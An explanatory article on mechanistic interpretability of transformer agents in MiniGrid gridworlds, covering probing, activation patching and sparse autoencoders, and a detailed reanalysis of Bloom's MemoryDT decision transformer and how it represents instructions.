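# Interpreting transformer agents in gridworlds: how they represent what they see and what they will do

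## Transformers that act in gridworlds, and how their activations are read

A gridworld is a small simulated environment made of squares. An agent occupies one square at a time and at each step takes one of a few actions, such as turning or moving forward. Researchers have long used gridworlds to study reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from reward. More recently, they have trained transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to act in gridworlds, and then examined how the numbers inside the trained networks encode what the agent has observed and what it will do next. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a trained network performs.

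Gridworlds suit interpretability research because the researcher knows the position of every wall and object, can find the shortest route with a few lines of code, and can move a single object, such as a key, and rerun the episode. Researchers still find it hard to tell how far a representation found in one network or grid holds in others. They also find it hard to tell whether a network that moves sensibly has worked out a route in advance or only contains a signal that correlates with the right move.

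### MiniGrid, policies and partial observation

Many gridworlds in this literature come from MiniGrid, a free software library. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes MiniGrid's environments as rectangles of tiles, each empty or holding an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. A short text called the mission states the task, such as "go to the red ball". Reward is sparse, meaning the agent gets none until it accomplishes the mission.

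A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it has observed into an action. By default, a MiniGrid agent sees only a square of 7×7 tiles in the direction it faces, and walls and closed doors block its view, according to *RIDE* (2020), a paper on exploration in such environments. Under this partial observation, a good policy has to use past observations too, whereas the current observation would be enough if the agent could always see the whole grid.

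The library's Memory task requires the agent to remember an object that is out of sight by the time it must choose which way to turn. According to *Memory*, a page of the Farama Foundation's official documentation, the agent starts in a small room where it sees an object, then walks down a narrow hallway to a fork with an object at either end. It must go to the one that matches the first. Success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), so an agent that succeeds in half the allowed steps gets 0.55. Going to the wrong object earns 0.

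The network receives each tile in its view as three numbers, for object type, colour and door state, so the whole view is 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* lists the object codes, including 0 for unseen, 1 for empty, 2 for wall, 4 for door, 5 for key and 6 for ball. A locked yellow door is (4, 4, 2). If the researcher feeds in the raw codes, the object type for a ball is just a slightly larger number than the one for a key, and some of the structure in how the network represents objects may come from this arbitrary numbering. Giving each object type its own on-off input avoids the problem.

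### The transformer in brief

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and may be observations and actions in a gridworld agent. The network first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream, and most of this field has adopted that description. The stream has one vector per token position, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

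The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers contain several heads that work in parallel, and heads move information between positions. Write x_j for the residual stream at position j. A head's output at position i is then

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

where the attention weights A_ij, which sum to 1 over j, fix how much comes from each position, and the learned matrices W_V and W_O fix what gets copied and in what form. In the GPT-style networks at issue here, a mask sets the weight on all later positions to zero. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) do no moving. They apply the same small non-linear network to each position separately.

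A final matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible output, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. Researchers usually track the difference between two logits instead, such as the logit for "left" minus the logit for "right". Because the final matrix is linear, this difference is the strength of the final residual stream along one direction (ignoring a rescaling step called layer normalisation).

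Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes, because one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the network would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect the 17th number in the vector to mean "key". Researchers instead look for a feature direction, which is a direction in the space of activations whose strength tracks a property such as "the instruction is a key".

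### How the networks came to act

Gridworld transformers have come to act by three routes: imitation of recorded episodes, training across many tasks, and prompting of a language model.

The decision transformer is an imitator. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, wrote each recorded episode out as one sequence,

(R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T)

where s_t is the observation at step t, a_t the action, and R̂_t the return-to-go (RTG), the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. Each step thus takes up three tokens, and a whole observation, all 147 numbers of it in MiniGrid, can go into a single one. At every observation token the network has to predict the recorded action that comes next. The mask hides that action but leaves the current return-to-go and the whole earlier sequence in view. So the residual stream at the observation token is the natural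 place to look for the choice.

During training, the return-to-go comes from the recorded episode, whose outcome is already known. At test time, the user sets it to the return they want. In the Memory task, the user can set it to 0.9 to request success within about a ninth of the allowed steps, or to 0 to request failure. After the network outputs an action, the environment returns a reward and a new observation, and the program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go before the next step. In tasks like Memory, where reward comes only at the end, the return-to-go stays the same for the whole episode. Chen and colleagues found that the return they requested and the return they got were highly correlated on every Atari and robot-control task they tried.

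A decision transformer can perform much better than the behaviour it was trained on. One test used Key-to-Door, a gridworld in which the agent must pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty room, and reach a door in a third. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time, while a decision transformer trained on 10,000 random episodes succeeded 94.6% of the time. Plain imitation of only the successful episodes in the same data reached 95.1%. Asking for a high return therefore seems to have roughly the same effect as filtering the data, which is to pick out what the agent did in episodes that ended well. Success rates alone aren't enough to establish whether anything inside the network plans ahead.

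Maze-solving transformers also learn by imitation, but they are not given a requested return. Each training text lists a maze's layout and then a correct path, and the network learns to predict the next token.

The second route is to train the network on many tasks so that it can handle new ones. The input contains experience from the new gridworld (observations, actions and rewards), from which the network must predict a good action. Its weights stay fixed at test time, so any improvement comes from having more experience in the input. This is why the method is called in-context reinforcement learning.

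Language models learn to predict text. They act in a gridworld when a researcher describes the grid in words or symbols and prompts them for a move.

Most of these networks learned by prediction rather than trial-and-error reward. Training adjusted their weights to reduce the gap between their predictions and the actions or words in the training data, without rewarding them for reaching the goal. However, the recordings often come from an agent that did learn from reward, and developers commonly give language models a later round of training with reward. Training by prediction can produce a network that copies a planner's output without planning, or one that plans because planning is the most efficient way to predict a planner. Only examining the network's internals can show which of these it learned.

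### Methods that observe

The simplest method is to plot the attention weights and see which earlier tokens a head draws on. Chen and colleagues did this for a successful Key-to-Door episode, using a version of their network that also predicted returns, and saw the weights peak around the moments when the agent picked up the key and reached the door. They took this to indicate that the network had associated those events with reward. That may well be right, but the plot can't establish it, because the weights A_ij show only where the head gets its information. W_V and W_O determine what the head copies, and later layers may not use the result. The plot is still a good way to choose which heads to test.

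Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting activations along the first two or three directions sometimes reveals a clear layout, such as points arranged like the squares of the grid. PCA needs no labels, so it can reveal structure that nobody thought to look for. But the amount of variance along a direction doesn't show how much that direction affects behavior. A property that determines every turn may account for very little variance, and the agent's distance from the start may account for a lot without affecting anything the agent does. The results also depend on which episodes are included.

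A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a transformer's activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = Wh + b from the activation vector h, and a non-linear probe adds one or more hidden layers. If a probe predicts the property well on episodes it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that property. If the probe is linear, the transformer's own layers could in principle use the same direction, since they also read the residual stream linearly, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show that they do.

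Non-linear probes can find information that linear probes miss, but they can also compute properties that the network itself doesn't. Suppose a network encodes only the coordinates of the agent and the goal. The number of steps between them on an open grid is |x_a − x_g| + |y_a − y_g|. A non-linear probe can learn this formula and report the distance accurately, although the network never computed it. A linear probe generally can't, because the formula contains absolute values. Controls, such as probing an untrained network, help expose such cases. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a property, since the property may be present in a form the probe can't read.

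With probes the researcher must name the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) remove that requirement. An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, usually much larger than the number of dimensions in h. An encoder computes the feature strengths f, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to give a reconstruction ĥ. In its standard form the training loss is

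L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which every active feature adds to, and the constant λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. A researcher then looks at the episodes in which a feature is strongly active and names it, perhaps "key straight ahead". At this stage, even a clear name describes only when a direction is active. The features also depend on λ, the size of the feature set and the training episodes, and the reconstruction omits information that may matter to behaviour.

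### Methods that change the activations

To test whether the network uses information found with a probe or an SAE, one needs an intervention, which means changing an activation during a run and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted.

Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one run into another. Take two Memory episodes that are identical except for the object in the first room, a key in one and a ball in the other, with the key on the left at the fork. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay out three runs. In the clean run the network processes the key episode and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run it processes the ball episode. In the patched run it processes the ball episode again, but with one activation overwritten by its stored value from the clean run. With the logit difference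 (left minus right) as the measure, the score is

(patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

If the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run 2, the score is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75. The patch has moved the output three quarters of the way from the ball answer to the key answer. A score of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 would mean it fully restored the clean result.

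A score of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the information is at the patched location, and the scores of different components need not add up to 1. Patching the entire final residual stream at the position that produces the action always gives exactly 1, because everything upstream has already had its effect, so this score doesn't help locate the components that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make this point more generally in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, noting that a late component inherits the clean values of everything before it.

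Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. If the output needs both components A and B, denoising only one of them doesn't restore the behaviour, so one would wrongly dismiss both. Noising either one disrupts the behaviour and so identifies it. If either A or B is enough, denoising one at a time identifies both, but noising one at a time misses them. Such redundancy is common in language models, where "backup" heads take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, so an important component can look minor under noising. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

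The choice of corrupted input matters at least as much. Patching traces only the difference between the two runs, so in the key-and-ball pair it will not find whatever detects walls, which are the same in both. Zhang and Nanda gave the language model GPT-2 XL factual questions and compared swapping a word for a similar one with adding random noise to the original word's embedding. The peak effect was two to five times as high with noise, and they suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in normal operation. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models, gives the same warning about overwriting activations with zeros. In gridworlds, it is therefore better to corrupt an episode by swapping in a different real object.

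*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the logit difference as the measure because it cancels out anything that raises both answers equally. For example, a component that only favours turning over walking forward would raise the logits for "left" and "right" equally, leaving their difference unchanged.

In a direct intervention, the researcher constructs the new activation instead of copying it. They can add a multiple of a feature direction to the residual stream, remove the stream's component along that direction, or flip the component's sign. These edits allow specific predictions. If a direction encodes "the instruction is a key", for example, reversing it should send the agent to the ball. If the agent does go to the ball, the direction affects behaviour, but this result is commonly misread for two reasons. A large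 enough push in almost any direction will disturb the output. The direction may also overlap with the one that raises the final layer's score for "left" relative to "right", in which case adding it changes the action without changing anything the network represents about keys. Repeating the edit with the key on the other side helps distinguish a real change of instruction from these effects, because a real change should then reverse the turn.

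### Four senses of "general"

Papers often describe a representation as general, and they may mean quite different things.

The weakest claim of generality is that the same direction encodes an object at different positions in one environment, such as a key two squares ahead and a key in the far corner of the view. A network that receives each tile through separate inputs could instead learn 49 unrelated key detectors, one for each tile. Fitting a probe on some positions and applying it to others directly tests whether the direction is shared.

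A representation generalizes across models if a second network, trained from a different random initialization or at a different size, learns the same one. Comparing the raw vectors can't test this, because the residual stream has no privileged axes and two networks could hold the same map of the grid in rotated form. We have to compare the structures of the two representations, or fit a transformation from one space to the other before comparing vectors.

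A probe can also be tested on the same network in new environments of one family, such as mazes with layouts that were not in the training data. A probe that works on held-out mazes is much more informative than one that works on held-out steps in familiar mazes, which the network may have memorised.

Generality across tasks is the hardest kind to achieve, because a representation formed for, say, reaching a goal must also serve for fetching a key. A small result from Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues should discourage optimism, although their agents were not transformers and learned by trial and error. They trained an agent in MiniGrid to go to a named object, then used parts of it to initialize an agent with the same mission in a 3D world. Reusing the part that selects actions made learning about 9% worse on average, and reusing the part that estimates value made it about 4% better. Results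 varied so much between runs that I would not rely on either figure.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results hold only for the distribution of inputs the researcher tested.

### A plan and an incidental feature

A plan, in the sense used here, is a representation of actions or states beyond the next step that the network forms before acting and on which its later behaviour depends. An incidental feature can be read from the activations and predicts behaviour just as well, but the choice does not depend on it. A corridor in the shape of a T is enough to show the difference, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for walls:

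```
# # # # # # #
# G . . . . #
# # # . # # #
# # # . # # #
# # # A # # #
```

The goal is at the left end in half of the episodes and at the right end in the other half, and the network sees the whole grid at every step. A researcher trains a probe on the activations at the starting square, and the probe predicts without error which way the agent will turn three moves later.

Both a planning network and a purely reactive network would produce this result. The planning network computes "up, up, up, left" at the start, and its attention heads retrieve the stored "left" at the junction. The reactive network encodes the side of the goal at the start because that is in the observation, and it moves up because the way is free. At the junction, it uses the current observation to turn towards the goal. The probe works on both networks because the goal is always on the side of the coming turn.

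If we overwrite "left" with "right" in each network's activations at the starting square and leave the later observations unchanged, the planning network turns right, into the empty arm. The reactive network still turns left, so the "left" we could read from its activations did not cause its turn.

Even this does not quite prove that the network plans its turn, because a network that stored only which side the goal was on, and used that information at the junction, would also turn right after the edit. Distinguishing a stored turn from a stored goal side requires a grid where the two differ, such as one where a wall blocks the left arm and the only route to a goal on the left begins with a right turn. If the stored value is still "left" in that grid, it represents the goal's side, even if it accurately predicted the network's turns in the plain T.

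## How a decision transformer behaves in a memory task

Joseph Bloom's work on the Memory task grew out of work on an easier task, MiniGrid's Dynamic Obstacles. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (February 2023), by Bloom and Paul Colognese, describes a small decision transformer for Dynamic Obstacles, in which the agent must cross a room to a green goal square while balls move around at random. If the agent walks into a ball or a wall, the episode ends with a reward of −1. Running out of time gives 0, and reaching the goal gives a positive reward.

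Bloom recorded the episodes while an agent was learning the task by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, so they include failures as well as successes. The decision transformer has a single layer with two attention heads, and it receives only the requested return and the current observation.

### Asking for a good or a bad score

The model's behavior roughly matched the requested return at three values. When the requested return was −1, the model walked into balls and stayed out of the goal. At 0, it avoided both until time ran out, and at 0.90, it avoided the balls and went to the goal. It avoided walls at every setting, although walking into one would also have scored −1.

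The requested return controlled the score poorly between 0 and 0.90. For example, a request for about 0.3 produced a score nearer 0.8. Bloom suspects this is because the recordings contain few low positive scores. He adds that training probably penalises finishing at the wrong time much less than failing when success was requested. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal decision transformer as a family of policies, one for each requested return, but Bloom's model seems to have learned about three policies.

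Because the network has only one layer, the return can influence the action only through the two heads. Bloom replaced each component's output with its average to see what that component did. Without head 1, the agent hit balls even when asked for a return of 0.9. An agent asked for −1 relied on different components to stay out of the goal, depending on its direction of approach. Without head 0, it entered the goal from above, but staying out from the left depended on the MLP.

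Some of the behaviour did not depend on the return at all. This network received MiniGrid's raw object and colour codes, and for the square directly in front of the agent, the observation's embedding changed the score for "forward" minus the score for "right" by

0.27 × (object code) − 0.742 × (colour code)

A wall (object 2, colour 5) gives −3.17, the goal (8, 1) gives 1.42, and a ball (6, 2) gives 0.14, close to the 0.27 for an empty square. The embedding therefore discourages walking into walls, but avoiding balls depends on head 1. Bloom later got mostly similar results with a better encoding.

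The embedding also favoured one turn over the other. According to Bloom, the PPO agent probably learned to succeed by going clockwise, so clockwise episodes dominated the recordings. If so, the transformer copied this preference from the recorded agent along with its useful behaviour.

Random obstacles make a high requested return ambiguous too, since some recorded episodes will have scored well by luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in such environments, requesting a high return favours actions that could turn out very well over those that do best on average. The Memory task largely avoids this problem because nothing in it moves by itself.

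### MemoryDT and the agent it imitates

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (Bloom, May 2023) introduced MemoryDT, a larger decision transformer for the Memory task. Bloom calls the object in the starting room the instruction and the two objects at the fork the targets. The instruction is either a key or a ball, and the key at the fork is on either the left or the right, so the task has only four versions. The agent needs both facts to choose the correct turn. If the instruction is a key, for example, the correct turn is left in one layout and right in the other.

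The shortest solution takes six steps: four forward, a turn, and one more forward. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), a follow-up that Bloom published in October with help from Jay Bailey, gives the best possible return as 0.892. Under the Farama Foundation's reward formula, this return implies a limit of 50 steps, so each wasted step lowers the return by 0.018.

The agent that produced the recordings was again trained with PPO, but this time it was a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past from step to step. It cannot access earlier observations directly, whereas a transformer can attend to any observation still in its input.

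Bloom recorded 24,000 episodes, sampling one third of them at temperature 1 and two thirds at temperature 5. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax. If the agent's logit for "left" is 5 higher than its logit for "right", it picks left about 148 times as often as right at temperature 1. At temperature 5 the gap shrinks to 1, and it picks left only 2.7 times as often. In the noisier episodes, the agent left its usual path and sometimes recovered, which gave the transformer examples of how to recover.

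MemoryDT has three layers, eight heads per layer and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its context holds 26 tokens, enough to cover nine steps, ending just before the ninth action. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023) points out that when a decision depends on a past event, the model's context has to contain both. MemoryDT's context does, because the agent reaches the fork after four steps, when the first observation is still well inside the window.

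### One routine and one choice

Bloom studied the model through an app that displayed its action probabilities while he moved the agent with the keyboard. This let him see what the model would do in places it would not normally go.

By default, MemoryDT follows a fixed routine with very high confidence. It walks to the end of the corridor, turns towards the matching object and walks forward. If the user requests a return of 0, it turns the other way and walks to the wrong object.

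The routine contains only one real choice, between left and right when the agent faces the wall at the end of the corridor. Bloom calls this place a decision square, a term from *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (March 2023), which studied a convolutional network, a type mostly used on images. In that work, a decision square is a point in the maze where the agent has to choose between two paths.

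After the turn, with one exception, MemoryDT goes forward whether or not it had favoured that turn. So if Bloom turned the agent towards the wrong object while requesting a return of 0.90, the model's next step would take the agent towards failure. An agent that consistently aimed to reach the matching object would turn round. MemoryDT behaves more as if the turn were final, which an imitator could reasonably learn if the recorded agent seldom reversed its turns.

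### What a request for zero does

When the requested return is 0, the agent on the routine path mostly follows the successful policy with its final turn reversed. Its action probabilities are much more spread out than at 0.90, especially when it has left that path. Some of the probability goes to actions such as "drop" and "done", which achieve nothing in this task.

The recordings may explain this. Only a narrow set of actions leads to a high return, while an episode can score 0 because the agent went to the wrong object or wandered until time ran out. The agent sampled at temperature 5 must also have produced more of the failures, so a return of 0 is evidence that the noisy agent was acting. A reader commenting on the earlier post described training a similar model on a mixture of successful and random play in another small grid. When asked for a return of 1, the model took the successful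 agent's actions, and when asked for 0, it gave every action the same probability. Bloom replied that this made sense to him, since there are many ways not to get a reward.

The requested return therefore works partly as a target and partly as a clue about which agent the network should imitate. Leaving the routine path provides a similar clue. Bloom found that pushing the agent off course could make the model act like the noisier agent. The model also had not learned how the return relates to the number of steps taken, so asking for 0.892 rather than 0.85 probably has little effect on its route.

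### The look back

The agent departs from its routine in one of the four versions of the task, when the instruction is a key and the key is on the left at the fork. With a requested return of about 0.9, the model doesn't seem to strongly favor any action at the decision square. If the user always takes the most probable action, the agent turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view, then turns right again and goes to the key.

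Three right turns leave the agent facing the same way as one left turn, but it reaches the correct object two steps later and scores about 0.856 instead of 0.892. When Bloom requested a score of 0 in the same situation, the model turned right, towards the ball, 88% of the time. He took this as a sign that the model "does 'know'" which action loses. That raises the question of why it would look at the instruction again when asked to win.

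Bloom used activation patching on this case. In the original run the logit difference, left minus right, was −0.066, close to even odds. Changing the instruction from a key to a ball moved it to −8.275, or odds of about 3,900 to 1 in favour of right. Patching showed that the information responsible for this change moves directly from the first observation to the observation at the decision square. The two runs differ in both the instruction and the correct turn, so the result doesn't show whether the network carries forward "key" or "left". The targets are also visible from the starting square, so the network could in principle determine the turn four steps early.

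In a second comparison, Bloom changed the requested return at every step but not the instruction, and the logit difference became −5.096. Copying layer 1's MLP output from the original run recovered 0.87 of the gap, bringing the difference back to about −0.72. Copying the MLP output of layer 2, the last layer, recovered none of it. Bloom could not explain this and wondered whether he had made a mistake.

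The score of 0 may have an ordinary explanation. If Bloom copied only what the last MLP adds to the residual stream, a 0 means that the MLP's contribution to left minus right hardly differs between the two runs, which is quite possible even when an earlier layer matters a great deal. If he copied the whole residual stream after the last layer, the score would have to be 1, and a 0 would point to a bug. Bloom also warned that changing the return in this way gives the model input unlike what it saw in training.

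Bloom also probably labels the two runs the wrong way round, with the original as a request for a return of 0 and the changed one as a request for 0.90. Near-even odds at a return of 0 would contradict his own figure of 88% for turning right. And once the instruction is a ball, right is the correct turn, so a strong push to the right fits a request for success, though Bloom reads it as failure. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* supports swapping the labels too, because it reports that reversing the instruction usually reverses the model's choice, but not at a return of 0.892 when the key is on the left.

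### Information gathering, habit or two mechanisms

With the labels corrected, the model already seems to have the information it would get by looking back. Changing the first observation shifts its logit difference by more than 8 at the decision square, so the activations there already distinguish a key from a ball. The first observation also stays in the context throughout the detour. This is evidence against the idea that the model looks back to gather information, at least if that means it has no other way to identify the instruction.

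A copied habit would explain the near-even odds well. If the recurrent agent turned left about half the time in this version of the task and otherwise turned right to begin a look back, a good imitator would give the two actions nearly equal probability. The logit difference of −0.066 corresponds to about 48% for left and 52% for right, ignoring the other actions. Because the transformer always takes the more probable action, it looks back every time.

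The recurrent agent may have looked because its memory could fail, or looking may have served no purpose in the task. PPO training often includes a small bonus for varied actions, and Bloom thinks the agent had learned to collect this bonus by inserting useless actions that reduced its reward only slightly. Two extra turns would lower the reward by only 0.036.

MemoryDT may also have separate mechanisms for winning and losing, with a defect in the winning one when the key is on the left. Bloom found that the requested return can change an attention pattern dramatically. In one first-layer head, the observation tokens attended to the first observation at both return settings, but many other tokens began attending to a single return token when the return was set to 0. That is compatible with separate mechanisms, but a single mechanism that takes the return as an input could also produce it.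 Separate mechanisms are also compatible with a copied habit, because the network would still need some mechanism to carry the habit out.

Several experiments could separate these possibilities:

- Count how often the recurrent agent looked back in the 24,000 recordings. If it did so about half the time in this version and rarely in the others, copying would be the obvious explanation. Bloom planned to compare the two agents' action preferences directly, but did not report doing so in either post.
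- Let the agent turn right twice, then replace the key now in view with a ball, leaving the first observation unchanged. If the model uses the second look, it should turn left, which from that position leads to the ball. If it is only completing a memorised sequence, it should turn right as before.
- Find the components that produce the wrong turn at a return of 0 and disable them. If the model still chooses correctly at 0.9 in the other versions of the task, winning and losing do rely on different parts of the network.

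On the published numbers, a copied habit seems the most likely explanation, but nobody appears to have run these tests.

### Later work on this model and similar agents

Bloom presented the May post as unfinished, with "no well understood circuits". It did not explain which heads and MLPs compute the choice, or how. The October follow-up examined how the model represents objects and left the circuits and the effect of the requested return for later. It also mentioned unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT detects a few separate ranges of return, which would fit the coarse control seen in the Dynamic Obstacles model. No explanation of MemoryDT's circuits seems to have followed.

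Work on similar agents has mostly been exploratory as well. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) plots attention patterns in decision transformers for other games and notes that few tools exist for understanding such models. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) explores VPT, a 250-million-parameter transformer that plays Minecraft.

Transformers that learn by trial and error in the environment would make a particularly useful comparison, since they couldn't have copied their behavior from an earlier agent. Bloom tried to train one to generate his recordings but gave up after losing some time on it. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a four-layer transformer agent trained this way, using maps of which parts of the image influenced its output at five stages of training. These maps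 don't show how the agent stores an instruction or turns it into an action.

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (2025) comes closest to the missing account, but it studies a different architecture, a recurrent agent that also learns a model of its environment. It isolates small subnetworks that are sufficient to store a memory and act on it.

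## How the memory-task model represents the objects it sees

To turn towards the matching object, MemoryDT has to distinguish a key from a ball. In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Joseph Bloom and Jay Bailey traced this distinction to the start of the computation, where learned vectors convert an observation into a token. They found one direction among these vectors that separates "the instruction is a key" from "the instruction is a ball", and used it to work out how to make the model turn the wrong way.

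### An observation as a sum of facts

Bloom's earlier Dynamic Obstacles model received MiniGrid's raw object codes, but for MemoryDT he replaced them with yes/no values. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* reports that each observation is a 7 × 7 × 20 array, with 20 values for each of the 49 squares in view, or 980 in total.

MiniGrid comes with a converter that produces arrays of this shape, and Bloom probably used it or something equivalent. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers*, the 20 facts about each square cover 11 object types, six colours and three door states. Exactly one type, one colour and one door state are true of any square, so 147 of the 980 facts are true at a time. A green key is recorded as "key", "green" and "open", because things that aren't doors get the code for an open door.

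Every fact has its own learned vector of 256 numbers, the width of the residual stream. The observation token is the sum of the vectors for the facts that are true:

O_t = Σ_{i,j,c} I_t(i, j, c) f_{i,j,c}

Here i is the column (counted from the left), j is the row (counted from the top), and c is the fact, such as "key" or "green". I_t(i, j, c) is 1 if the fact is true of that cell at step t and 0 otherwise, and f_{i,j,c} is the learned vector for that fact in that cell. A language model embeds words in the same way, except that a word contributes one vector and an observation contributes 147.

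The agent always occupies (3,6) in its own view, in the middle of the bottom row, and faces up the grid:

```
     0 1 2 3 4 5 6
  0  . . . . . . .
  1  . . . . . . .
  2  . T . . D T .
  3  . . . . . . .
  4  . . . . . . .
  5  D . . . . . .
  6  . E S A . E .
```

A is the agent, and S is where it sees the instruction at the start. T marks the two targets as seen from the start, and E marks the same targets as seen from the end of the corridor. The squares marked D matter for an experiment described below.

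Take a first frame with a green key at (2,6) and a green ball at (5,2), and let r stand for everything else in view. The token is

O = f_{2,6,key} + f_{2,6,green} + f_{2,6,open} + f_{5,2,ball} + f_{5,2,green} + f_{5,2,open} + r

Replacing the key with a green ball changes only one term, so the token changes by f_{2,6,ball} − f_{2,6,key}. All later effects of changing the instruction from a key to a ball come from this difference.

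Bloom stresses that the encoding contains no information about how squares relate to each other, so the network receives "key at (2,6)" and "key at (4,2)" as two independent facts. Their vectors start out random and unrelated, so the network must have learned any resemblance they have after training.

### The correct turn is an exclusive or

Let A be 1 if the instruction is a key and 0 if it is a ball. Let B be 1 if the ball is the left-hand target and 0 if the key is. The four versions of the task are then:

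| Instruction | Left-hand target | A | B | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | key | 1 | 0 | left |
| key | ball | 1 | 1 | right |
| ball | key | 0 | 0 | right |
| ball | ball | 0 | 1 | left |

Left is correct when exactly one of A and B is 1. Logicians call this function the exclusive or, written A XOR B.

No linear reading of the first frame can compute it. A linear reading is a score s = w·O + b that should be positive for left and negative for right. Since O is a sum, s is also a sum, with one part that depends on the instruction, another that depends on the targets, and a constant. It follows that

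s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(1,1) + s(0,0)

because each side contains both instruction parts and both target parts once. But the two cases on the left of the equation call for positive scores, and the two on the right call for negative ones, so the two sides can't be equal. The best linear reading gets three of the four versions right.

Bloom and Bailey say this stops the model from solving the entire task in the first observation. That seems too strong, because the targets are visible in the first frame and the network could work out the correct turn at that token as early as the first layer's non-linear MLP. The argument does rule out a direction in the embedding that encodes the correct turn.

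The exclusive or is also convenient for experiments because changing either input always reverses the correct turn. In all four versions, researchers can therefore predict which way the agent should turn after an edit to the instruction.

### Opposite vectors and clusters

All the vectors started with a length of about 0.32. Training made some much longer, especially those for keys, balls and the colour green, but barely changed those for facts that rarely came up. The vector for a ball at (2,6), an instruction seen from the start, was among the longest. So was the vector for a ball at (0,6), which is harder to explain because Bloom and Bailey say a ball can appear there only if the agent has moved it.

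They compared the directions of the 98 key and ball vectors using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. They calculated it for every pair and used a clustering algorithm to put similar vectors next to each other.

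The vectors for a key and a ball at the same position tended to point in nearly opposite directions. A square can't hold both objects, so one direction can represent both, with positive values for a key and negative values for a ball. Some facts that tend to be true together had similar vectors. For example, a key at (1,2) and a ball at (5,2) had similar vectors, and together they make up one target layout as seen from the start.

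The agent's movements can explain why keys at (0,5), (2,6) and (4,2) formed a cluster, whereas co-occurrence in a frame can't, because the starting room contains only one object. The instruction is at (2,6) when the agent starts. If the agent walks three steps and turns left, the instruction is one square ahead and three to the left, at (0,5). If it walks four steps and turns right twice to look back, the instruction is four squares ahead and one to the right, at (4,2). Looking back a step earlier puts it at (4,3). A key in any of these squares means that the instruction is a key. Bloom and Bailey therefore suggest that vectors also become similar when they have the same implications for what the agent should do.

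They relate these patterns to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions overlap. Earlier research on toy networks found that features which never occur together often point in opposite directions. In isotropic superposition, the directions spread as far apart as they can, while in anisotropic superposition, features with similar effects cluster together. The instruction vectors look more anisotropic.

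The 98 vectors for keys and balls could all be at right angles to each other in 256 dimensions, though the full set of 980 could not, and only a few of the 98 matter in this task. So a lack of dimensions is probably not the main reason they aren't at right angles. Bloom and Bailey suggest a simpler explanation, that training pushes vectors with the same implications together and those with opposite implications apart, though they don't know of a precise theory of this.

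They also ask why the opposite pairs weren't more exactly opposite, and wonder whether the model needed more training. The vectors' random starting values may be enough to explain it, because training did not apply weight decay, which would have steadily shrunk them. Suppose a key vector and a ball vector each have length 0.8, their learned parts are exactly opposite, and their random parts, each of length 0.32, are at right angles to everything else. The cosine similarity is then −(0.8² − 0.32²)/0.8² = −0.84. If the vectors were longer and the random parts stayed the same size, it would be closer to −1.

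### The instruction direction

Bloom and Bailey next applied principal component analysis to the embedding vectors for the keys and balls at (2,6), (0,5), (4,2) and (4,3). They chose vectors that seemed to share a meaning because analyzing the whole embedding had not been informative. The first two components explained 85.12% of the variance, and the first alone explained about 60%.

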